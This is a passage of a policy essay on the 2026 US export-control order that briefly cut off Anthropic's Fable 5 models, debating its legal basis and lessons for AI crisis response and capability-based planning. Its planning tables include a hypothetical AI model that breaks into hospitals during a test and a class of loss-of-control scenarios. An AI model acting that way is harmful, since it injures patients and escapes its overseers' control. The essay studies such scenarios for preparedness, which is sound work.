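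According to DW, Lutnick's letter, seen by Reuters, tied the reversal to promises from Anthropic, including one to proactively look for and deal with security problems. Anthropic's own list is more detailed. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give the government earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help test them. It will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication. It also promised to provide computing power for joint research, help write a voluntary industry standard, and take part in the government's vulnerability clearinghouse.

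Lutnick's public explanation was much vaguer. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Another developer could not tell from this what its own model would have to do to avoid a similar letter.

### What did the government ask of OpenAI?

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the partial approval. Some accounts say the government blocked or licensed the release, while others describe a voluntary delay. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says the company showed officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch. "At their request", it then began the release with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said such a process should not become "the long-term default", but accepted it as the quickest way to a wider release.

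OpenAI therefore staged the release at the government's request. It said it did so voluntarily, and it did not describe a legal order like the one Anthropic had received.

It is unclear how much choice OpenAI had over its customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' names. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved about 20 companies and that OpenAI had not expected such tight limits. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), for *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent names and the government gave feedback.

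These descriptions are compatible, because a company can voluntarily submit a list and still treat an official's objection to a name as final. OpenAI also hoped to get permission for a broad release within weeks, which gave it a reason to make the arrangement sound more voluntary than it was.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls, which normally govern physical goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. BIS can privately notify a company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a given export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would usually need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop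 sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department had never before used one to cut off a commercial AI model already in public use.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

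For the letter to be lawful as Lutnick wrote it, three things have to be true:

1. The model itself is technology that the export rules cover.
2. The risk from a few countries' intelligence services can justify a licence for foreigners from every country.
3. Letting someone use the model counts as exporting it.

The first claim is new. The Biden administration had briefly controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology because anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy, but Anthropic's users never receive them.

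The second claim is hard to justify because the same licence requirement applied to a nurse in Canada and a Chinese military hacker. Mayer Brown does accept that concern about foreign intelligence services has a factual basis, given what these models can reportedly do.

The third claim is the weakest. It relies partly on the idea of a deemed export. If an American engineer in California shows a Chinese colleague the design of a controlled chip, the law treats this as an export to China even though the design hasn't left the country. But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, which means the foreigner must actually learn something about the technology or code.

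Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable 5 user learns nothing of that kind, because the user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

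In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. This is weaker evidence than the BIS opinions, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm powers an agency may already have.

The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The competitor can gradually copy some of the model's abilities this way without access to the weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If a competitor can copy a model from enough of its answers, the government could argue that providing those answers amounts to releasing the technology.

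Harvard Law Review compares copying a model through its answers to reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to something like the original. It is hard to see why the rule should treat the possibility of copying a model more strictly.

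If distilling a useful copy of a model took a million answers, a hospital worker who asked 50 questions a day would need almost 55 years to collect them. Distillation is a good reason to watch for bulk users and cut them off, but it hardly justifies requiring a licence for every foreign customer.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a different theory, in which some individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use hacking tools that the rules already cover. This would solve the problem of release, because the model clearly releases its answers to the user. But it would cover only dangerous answers, which brings the dispute back to how well Anthropic's filters worked. Lutnick also restricted the models by name, without mentioning particular kinds of answer.

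Rozenshtein considers the legal basis for the order at least plausible. It is strongest as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the model weights. But some of those employees might have been the people best able to repair the safeguards.

The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 export control law sets out for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it.

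On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion dropped the case after Fable 5 returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court never decided whether answering a prompt is an export, so Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer, which would face the same uncertainty.

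### What did the restriction achieve?

The clearest gain was the new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says that any answers that get through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. However, the filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The restrictions probably did not make anyone much safer. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have got the same results from eight other models throughout the 18 days. Anthropic also reports that government testers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its findings do little to support a worldwide withdrawal.

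Anthropic's promises of earlier testing and faster warnings may matter more than the filter, because they could help with the next model, which may be more dangerous. Supporters of quick action can fairly say that officials got little from Anthropic by asking on Friday, but got a better filter and a list of commitments within three weeks of the letter. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass made a similar case to Semafor, saying the government had protected security in "just two weeks" while keeping America's lead in AI.

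But Anthropic might have agreed to much of this anyway. It had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it removed SK Telecom when the White House asked, without any threat of export controls. The order probably sped up the repair, but it is much less clear that the government had to cut off every foreign user to get the repair made.

The restrictions also harmed defenders. *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) reports that South Korean agencies and companies lost access just after joining Glasswing. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. American organisations also lost access, although they were not the target.

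About 100 security professionals, many of whom find flaws and protect networks for a living, signed an open letter demanding that the government reverse the order. Alex Stamos of Corridor led the effort. The signers wrote that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

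The signers' two main claims are in tension, though. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they also said other leading models had the same problem. If those models could do the work in Amazon's report, defenders could use them too. Defenders' actual losses were Mythos 5's more advanced abilities and the time it took to switch tools. Fable 5 had been public for only four days, so few hospitals could have come to depend on it.

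The restrictions probably delayed repairs to open-source software only slightly, because maintainers already had far more reported flaws than they could patch. Finding more in late June would mostly have lengthened the queue. Two weeks without the best tool could have delayed repairs more at a company that fixes its own code, such as Mozilla.

The diplomatic damage may last longer. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can cut off access. The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese competitors gained ground. *The Anthropic episode*, by Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, suggests that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and warns Europeans against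 reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. Christakis is probably right about the intention, since Americans lost access as well, but a hospital in Lyon that lost its model during an attack would suffer the same harm whatever the intention.

The public record does not show what Commerce's technical experts concluded, whether they tested rival models in the same way, or whether anyone hostile had used the bypass. If officials had solid evidence that a Chinese group was already using the bypass to attack American networks, a withdrawal within hours could have been reasonable, despite its consequences. If they had only Amazon's report, requesting a new filter within a week would have been better.

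### Was it political leverage?

Many people suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic. The government had already declared the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out "forever". Officials also said they had no plans to restrict other companies' models.

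Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and several facts support him. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors. Officials told Axios that they had left other models alone because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to hold back a model close to that level. The administration also lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, which suggests that it was not retaliating, although it could still have used the shutdown to win concessions.

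The most likely explanation is a real security concern made worse by months of distrust. Officials who already thought Anthropic arrogant would have been quicker to dismiss "the weakness is minor" as an excuse, and Anthropic had reason to see a vague national security warning as part of the same dispute. Hegseth's remark is good evidence of hostility in the administration, but he runs the Pentagon and the letter came from Commerce. Lutnick could have reduced the suspicion by publishing the standard he applied and the results for comparable models, without revealing how the bypass worked.

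## Why do rushed crisis measures go wrong, and what prevents it?

Rushed measures usually go wrong because officials act on information nobody has checked, using powers meant for another purpose. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, set out a detailed version of this argument for AI. They are fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and they wrote three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. Their argument has four steps:

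1. A government that hasn't prepared for a dangerous AI capability can only crack down on it or live with it.
2. If civilian agencies can't respond, intelligence agencies and the military fill the gap, and they tend to favour secrecy and central control.
3. Hurried decisions rest on thin evidence, so officials deal with whichever danger happens to come to their attention.
4. Developers see what happens to a company whose model alarms officials, and they keep quiet about the next danger.

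### How much of this has evidence?

The June 2026 restriction supports the claim about crackdowns, but not that they were the only option. Just Security similarly warned that, without broader safety rules, Commerce might have no tool except private orders to single companies. But two weeks after the Anthropic letter, officials got OpenAI to begin a release with a small group of partners, without a new law. A middle course was also available on 12 June, but nobody had worked it out in advance.

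The claim about being forced to accept a danger is strongest for decisions that can't be reversed, such as releasing an open-weight model or shipping advanced chips. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that Mythos was a fairly easy case, because defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start to patch their software. Defences against an engineered disease, such as vaccines and stocks of protective equipment, take much longer to prepare, so a government that starts only when a model that could help create one appears will be too late.

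The evidence that this work is shifting to security agencies is mixed. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and in October President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of the AI task force. But the June letter came from Commerce, a civilian department, and Commerce's own testers examined Anthropic's safeguards. It is also unclear whether weak civilian agencies caused the shift, since the president may simply prefer to give this work to intelligence officials.

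The events of June are better evidence that officials focus on the most visible risks. Amazon reported a weakness in one model, and officials restricted that model although, according to Anthropic's tests, eight others could produce the same results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if the restriction was justified, the administration should have sent letters to other developers too. Officials said that no other model had reached Mythos's level, but Amazon's report was about results that weaker models could match.

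The claim that developers learn to stay silent has the least evidence. Leicht and Phillips-Robins offer only a hypothetical in which a company finds that its next model could help make biological weapons and its executives hesitate to tell anyone. Bailey also gives no example of a withheld warning when discussing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Such examples would be hard to find even if they existed. Silence is also risky for a company because someone else may raise the alarm, as Amazon did about Anthropic's model in June.

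However, organisations do sometimes keep bad news from the government. An analysis of news reports and announcements, described in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026), found that hospitals don't tell the federal government about some of the incidents that delay surgery or divert ambulances.

### Blaming the wrong attacker

In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 US military systems while about 2,000 marines were deploying for a possible war with Iraq. Investigators found that some of the traffic had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq. This raised the question of whether Iraq was responsible (National Security Archive, 2023). After three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who was guiding them.

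The early evidence fitted almost anyone. *Hacker breaks into Pentagon computer* (Carlin, 1998) listed mischievous teenagers, Saddam Hussein, North Korea and a drug cartel as possible culprits. These suspicions did little damage because the United States did not retaliate before the investigation finished.

On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats. The commander at the scene soon had doubts and recommended a full review before any further action, but President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, without waiting for that review. Three days later, Congress authorised the use of force in Vietnam. A historian at the NSA later concluded that no attack had taken place that night.

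False reports can also keep spreading after someone has disproved them. On 10 November 2011 an Illinois intelligence centre reported that hackers in Russia had burned out a pump at a small water utility. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had found no evidence of an intrusion. A contractor had logged in from Russia while on holiday there, months before the pump failed. The department publicly blamed the Illinois centre, but according to Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump*, a Senate investigation found that the department's own intelligence office had passed the same claim to Congress and the intelligence agencies.

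A state intelligence centre was again involved in July 2026, this time in Minnesota. WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) reports that the centre found that attacks on local water systems were "aligned" with an earlier campaign by hackers linked to Iran. That may well be right, but similar methods are weaker evidence than data tracing the attacks to a particular group. Shared AI tools could make similar methods even weaker evidence, because unrelated groups using the same tool may leave similar traces.

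Officials can usually wait to accuse anyone of an attack. A water utility, for example, can disconnect its pump controllers and restore a backup without knowing who attacked it. The attacker's identity matters sooner if officials want to disable a server abroad or expect a second, worse attack. In those cases, they should say how confident they are about who was responsible, and why.

### Disclosing too early, and hurting the defenders

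Rumours about the PHP flaws began on 20 October 2026, two days before the patch was due for release. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, said that people everywhere immediately began looking for the flaws and trying to build exploits, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Britain took more than 30 government services offline. TechTarget considers some shutdowns inevitable, but the leak led to a rushed response instead of planned maintenance.

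A government can cause the same problem by announcing what it has just learned. But staying silent is also risky, since at least one attacker was trying to exploit the PHP flaws before the patch came out. An early warning should therefore give operators instructions, such as disconnecting a type of server, and leave out details that would help someone find the flaw.

Publishing details about attackers can also do harm. In March 2012 Microsoft took legal action against dozens of botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Krebs on Security (2012) reported complaints that Microsoft had published information researchers had shared in confidence about the suspected criminals. Critics feared this had delayed or derailed many police investigations.

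Another Microsoft operation interfered with defenders' work more directly. In June 2013, the company and the FBI disrupted Citadel, a family of botnets used to steal from bank accounts. They seized about 4,000 domain names through which infected computers received instructions. A researcher calculated that security researchers already controlled nearly 1,000 of these (The Register, 2013). Infected computers were contacting the researchers' servers, so the researchers could alert the owners' internet providers. After the seizure, they could no longer do this for several thousand computers, according to iTnews' *Microsoft defends sinkholing Citadel*. Microsoft said it was working to get the necessary data back to them.

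A later operation, Microsoft's 2020 action against the Necurs botnet, avoided this mistake. Researchers had worked out 6.1 million domain names that the botnet might use over the next 25 months. The court order covered existing Necurs domains but exempted those belonging to legitimate researchers, according to Shadowserver's *Has the sun set on the Necurs botnet*. The exemption took only one clause, but someone had to talk to the researchers beforehand to learn which domains to exempt.

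Public consultation can catch such mistakes too. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, compares the Fable 5 dispute with an earlier one over the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which dozens of countries coordinate export controls. In 2015 the Commerce Department proposed a rule on hacking software that would also have restricted tools and information that defenders exchange across borders. Security researchers objected during the consultation, Commerce dropped the draft, and the participating countries later added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to incidents. The letter to Anthropic took effect immediately, so defenders could object only after they had lost access.

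### Powers that outlast the emergency

After the terrorist attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that let police search homes and confine people to a particular area without a judge's prior approval. Within weeks the authorities used it to confine 24 climate activists before a United Nations summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times. It ended after almost two years, when a new law made milder versions of several of its powers permanent.

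In 1973 a US Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1933. Together they gave the president access to about 470 special legal provisions. Congress responded in 1976 with a law under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. An expiry date does little to limit emergency powers if the official who holds them can renew them alone.

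Officials can also be tempted to use an old emergency declaration for a new purpose. Harvard Law Review considers whether the Trump administration could have restricted Fable 5 under an emergency declared in 2019 over foreign threats to US communications technology. It concludes that the earlier order would fit poorly because it deals with imports from foreign adversaries, not exports of an American product.

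Commerce withdrew the Anthropic controls after 18 days, but the precedent remains. Marcus Burnside, a lawyer writing for companies that depend on AI, warned that "the government now knows the tool works" and that these companies should expect another such order.

### The cases for restraint, discretion and speed

Investor Marc Andreessen and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks dismiss most fears about AI as hypothetical. Leicht and Phillips-Robins agree with them that restraint can be the best response to technical progress. Restraint is clearly best when an order would not reduce the danger. If an attacker can get the same help from eight other models, ordering one withdrawn mostly hurts its legitimate users.

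The argument for restraint is weaker when harm is under way and officials can stop it. Even Sacks has called the cyber risks from Mythos "more on the real side". People who dislike regulation also have a reason to want a plan, because a president who sees hospitals closing on television will act, and a prepared five-day limit on one feature would damage the industry less than an improvised ban.

Others doubt that any plan will fit a new threat. They can point to the 1998 intrusions, which happened in the same month that the FBI and the Justice Department set up a new centre to coordinate cyber investigations. Its first director, Michael Vatis, told the National Security Archive that having one body coordinate the agencies led to a fast conclusion. Vatis was assessing an organisation he had led, but three weeks was a respectable time to reach one. In PBS News' *What we know about the cyberattacks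 on water systems in 7 states*, former FBI official Cynthia Kaiser similarly says the agencies have always managed to pull together for big events. She worries more about what understaffed agencies miss on ordinary days.

Advocates of discretion are right about technical decisions. Nobody could have written instructions in 2020 for the Exchange attacks of 2021, and Microsoft improvised a good one-click fix. The argument for discretion is less convincing when it comes to legal authority. Officials can work out how to clean a server during an emergency, but if they have to invent the power to order the cleanup, they may lose days to a court case. Even the 1998 centre was less improvised than it looks, since a government exercise the year before had already exposed the lack of coordination.

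Delay can also do more harm than overreaction. In the WordPress emergency of July 2026, attacks began 90 minutes after the patch. UT Austin RSOC reports that a security centre for state and local governments observed automated attacks on its members. Researchers counted more than 100 hidden administrator accounts that intruders had created on decoy servers. An official who waited a day for certainty would have left members' sites exposed.

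The argument for speed is strongest when a measure is easy to reverse. A website taken offline can be restored in an hour if the warning was false. Bombing a country or publishing a software flaw can't be undone, and shutting down a service that hospitals rely on may harm patients before anyone can restore it. Officials should therefore require more evidence for measures that are harder to reverse.

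### Seven safeguards, and how each could fail

With triggers agreed in advance, everyone knows how much evidence justifies each measure. For example, confirmed break-ins at five hospitals and matching records from the AI developer might justify restricting one AI feature for 72 hours. Triggers fail when the threat takes an unexpected form, or when officials treat them as permission to wait. The rules could let the decision-maker act before a trigger is met, provided they record the reason at the time.

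A published legal basis lets companies know the rules before an emergency. The Cato Institute sets out four useful tests: people should be able to read the rule, the rule should exist before the government applies it, officials should have clear authority, and similar cases should get similar treatment. The June order did badly on all four. Commerce did not publish its letter, which became public only when Bloomberg printed it four days later. Publishing the legal basis would still achieve little if the law merely allowed "any action necessary for national security".

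Naming a civilian decision-maker keeps the decision away from agencies that may want to use the same model or flaw for spying. It also gives Congress someone to question. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is a civilian, so civilian status alone doesn't prevent a hasty order. The arrangement also fails if the official can't be reached or has other interests in the outcome, as a commerce secretary in trade talks does. The rules need to name a deputy and specify who takes over when there is a conflict of interest.

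Technical advice from outside the affected company would have helped on 12 June, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Independent advisers are hard to find because many people who understand frontier models work for a developer or one of its competitors or investors. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider CAISI the best source of expertise in the US government and want it to have more staff. CAISI could also keep a short list of university researchers and foreign government testers who have security clearance and have declared their interests. Even good advisers may need days to test a model, so officials should ask them a narrow question, such as whether an older model can produce the same exploit.

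Automatic expiry works only if renewing an emergency restriction is harder than letting it lapse. A restriction could end after three days unless a second official, from another department, finds new evidence for keeping it. If both officials answer to the same president, the second may approve the renewal without checking the evidence, so a longer extension should require approval from a judge or Congress.

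A fast appeal would let affected companies get a mistake corrected while the order is still in force. Legion LegalTech took 11 days to sue over the Fable 5 order, and access returned before the court ruled. A judge with a security clearance could decide within 48 hours. Customers as well as developers need the right to appeal, because a developer may accept a bad order to stay on good terms with the government. Even so, judges often defer to officials on national security, and no appeal will finish within the first six hours. Compensating people harmed by an unjustified order would partly make up for these limits.

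Independent review after an incident can find mistakes that an agency would rather not report, as the Senate's review did with the Illinois pump. But the government under review may control the reviewers. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated Log4Shell, while they were studying Chinese hacking of American telecoms companies. A board whose members Congress appointed for fixed terms would be harder to dismiss.

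### Six hours and an unconfirmed report

At noon, a security company tells CISA that eight US hospitals have lost access to patient records since early morning. It thinks a widely used AI model is driving the attacks, because commands on two of the hospitals' networks look like the model's output. Officials have until 6 p.m. to limit the damage.

The 65 disruptions in Van Alstin's article average little more than one a month, so eight in a morning probably have a common cause. That cause could still be a faulty update rather than an attack, and the hospitals themselves may not know which. *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (Topping, 2026) describes an outage in November 2026 that forced the hospital to divert ambulances and postpone non-urgent care, although the hospital only suspected a cyber cause.

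In the improvised response, officials order the developer to withdraw the model from everyone, and users lose access at 1 p.m. That timing is optimistic, since Anthropic's users lost access more than four hours after Lutnick's letter arrived.

Under agreed rules, the response has four stages:

1. The named official asks the developer to search its records for the eight hospitals' internet addresses. CISA collects logs from the hospitals, and outside advisers check whether other models could do the same work. Every hospital gets a short warning to check its offline backups, with no mention of a model or a country.
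2. If the records match, the developer blocks the accounts involved.
3. If the attacks continue, the official orders a 72-hour limit on letting the model run commands on networks unattended. Customers whose identity the developer has already verified keep the feature.
4. Officials withdraw the model only if the limit fails. The withdrawal lapses after a day unless a second official renews it.

Suppose that, if the report is true, attackers break into four more hospitals every hour. Blocking accounts stops three quarters of the attacks, and limiting the feature stops the rest. Withdrawing the model also stops them all, but seriously disrupts three hospitals that use it to schedule treatment or monitor their own networks. The developer blocks the accounts at 2 p.m. and limits the feature at 4 p.m. A contact who answers at once would let it take each step an hour earlier.

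| Response | More hospitals in trouble by 6 p.m. if the report is false | If it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised withdrawal at 1 p.m. | 3 | 7 (4 attacked, 3 disrupted by the order) |
| Staged response without a ready contact | 0 | 10 |
| Staged response with a ready contact | 0 | 6 |

Without a ready contact, the staged response does better only if the report is more likely to be false than true. At even odds, both responses leave an average of five more hospitals in trouble. Officials who were 80% sure the report was true would do less harm by withdrawing the model at once, which supports the argument for speed. The rules should let officials skip stages when the evidence is that strong.

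With a ready contact, the staged response does better whether the report is true or false. If the report is true, having a phone number that someone answers and a developer who already knows what to search for gains an hour, which saves four hospitals. Under either response, a false report would lead staff to spend the afternoon checking backups and might make them take the next warning less seriously, but the improvised order would also have shut down a working model for every customer in the country.

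These figures assume that the attackers have no other model. If they could switch within an hour and attack as fast as before, the improvised order would leave 23 more hospitals in trouble by 6 p.m., and either staged response would leave 21. Restricting the model would then barely matter, and officials would do more good by helping hospitals disconnect exposed systems, so the advisers need to find out in the first hour whether other models could do the same work.

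## How can a government plan for attacks it cannot predict?

A government can plan for the attack it considers most likely, or it can build abilities that would help in many different attacks. Planning for the most likely attack works well if the forecast is right. The NCSC found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026, so preparing for similar attacks is sensible. But a government that had prepared only for one skilled intruder inside a power company would have a few control-system specialists, who could do little for 200 clinics with locked files.

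### Ready for flu

Britain made this kind of mistake before COVID-19. Its official risk assessments described two kinds of outbreak. In the 2019 edition's scenarios, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people, while an outbreak of any other new disease would kill 200. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* explains that officials based the second scenario on SARS, which spread in 2002 and 2003 but never became a pandemic. They therefore wrote a pandemic strategy only for influenza.

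That strategy, from 2011, assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading. It aimed to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks and never mentioned suppressing the outbreak. Health officials knew how to trace and isolate the contacts of infected people, but had planned to do so only for small outbreaks. When a coronavirus caused a pandemic in 2020, ministers abandoned the strategy and imposed a lockdown without guidelines for when to use one.

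The 2011 strategy was supposed to be flexible, and one description called it "ready for flu, ready for anything", but nobody had properly tested that claim. Planners need to test each capability against emergencies that differ from the one they had in mind. Senior health officials told the inquiry that they had relied too much on plans and now wanted a set of capabilities they could combine to suit the disease.

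Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said it did not have the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Limited capacity is a fair objection to writing a full plan for every scenario. It is a weaker objection to capability-based planning, which defence planners have long used, because that method needs only a single list of abilities, tested against many scenarios.

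AI safety researchers have moved in a similar direction. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries to set research priorities. They made society's ability to withstand failures and misuse a separate priority because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

### Rating abilities against scenarios

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a procedure for AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They choose scenarios, rate government capabilities against each one, and apply a rule to decide which capabilities matter most.

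A government can plan with a set of scenarios chosen for variety instead of likelihood. The scenarios fall into four classes: AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over an AI system, and concentration of power. Each class has three axes with two values each, which gives eight combinations. The cyber axes are whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts alone or a person approves the decisive step. An attack in which a state's AI agents sabotage a power grid without human approval would be intended, concentrated and autonomous. An attack by hundreds of criminals directing a freely available model would be intended, widespread and human-approved. If several scenarios fit one combination, the set includes the most severe.

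The axes are meant to expose bias. In the 2000s the US government based a national list of capabilities on 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism. Choosing axes in advance also takes judgement, but other people can see the choice and challenge it.

A capability combines an action with a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed model. Raters judge each capability in each scenario on three yes-or-no gates and two scales.

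| Rating | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much does it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Externalities (X) | How much harm does using it cause? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the danger) |

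A government then chooses a decision rule. The no-regret rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing severe harm. A capability's score is the number of scenarios *s* that meet three conditions:

|{s : A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the outer bars mean "count". An invented example with two capabilities and three cyber scenarios shows how this works.

| Capability | Scenario | A | E | X | Counts? |
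|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one body in charge and connect everyone to it | Criminals attack clinics with a downloaded model | Yes | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| | A state sabotages the grid through a commercial model | Yes | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| | A model breaks into hospitals during a test | Yes | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Cut off access to the model | Criminals attack clinics with a downloaded model | No | – | – | No |
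| | A state sabotages the grid through a commercial model | Yes | 3 | 3 | No |
| | A model breaks into hospitals during a test | Yes | 3 | 1 | Yes |

Coordination scores three and the cut-off scores one. The cut-off fails the first gate in the scenario with the criminals, because nobody can recall the copies they downloaded. In the grid scenario, the cut-off would stop the attack, but hospitals that depend on the model would also lose access to it.

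Another rule counts only decisive capabilities, meaning those with E = 3 and X no higher than 2. Under this rule, coordination scores zero and the cut-off still scores one, so the ranking reverses. Mengesha and colleagues also describe rules for capabilities that require only money and effort, for those with no substitute, and for those with no substitute in the most severe scenarios.

The no-regret formula leaves out the deployable gate. A high score means that a capability is worth having, and a "no" on the gate means that the government must prepare the capability before the emergency.

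### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list. Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under almost every rule, so a government could start on both before its ministers agreed on a strategy. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model was decisive in 32%, more than any other capability.

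Across all the scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. The gap between what a scenario required and what a competent government could improvise was 36% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological weapons, 57% for concentration of power and 62% for loss of control. In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government with only 11 of those 12 might still fail.

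These are early results, and Mengesha and colleagues say they do not hold them strongly. Members of the research team made the ratings, and they rated each capability at most twice. They had not yet coded the severity of the cyber scenarios, so the rule for the worst cases can't yet rank capabilities for cyberattacks. Four classes with eight combinations each should produce 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. Rating all 65 capabilities with several experts would take thousands of judgements. The method also does not specify when a government should act, so it can't replace agreed triggers.

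The low figure for cyberattacks counts against the broad claim that governments are unprepared for AI emergencies. Many governments already have a response centre, police investigators and experience of issuing warnings for cyberattacks, and they can extend these to AI-enabled attacks. They might have to start almost from nothing when planning for loss of control over AI.

But the finding does not show that any particular government is ready. The deployable gate assumes a generally competent state, so it doesn't account for an agency like CISA that has lost almost a third of its staff. It also tests whether a government can do something at all, but barely measures how many times it can do it in a week. A team that can rebuild one hospital's network would pass the gate even if 200 hospitals needed the same help.

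### Two earlier assessments

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic about the US government. They divided the handling of a threat into three stages, in which officials detect it, report it to someone senior, and respond. They thought a warning could easily fail to get through at the second stage, because a junior official might not know whom to tell, or a senior one might not understand why it mattered. Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with AI developers' employees, a hotline with trained staff, written plans with triggers, and drills.

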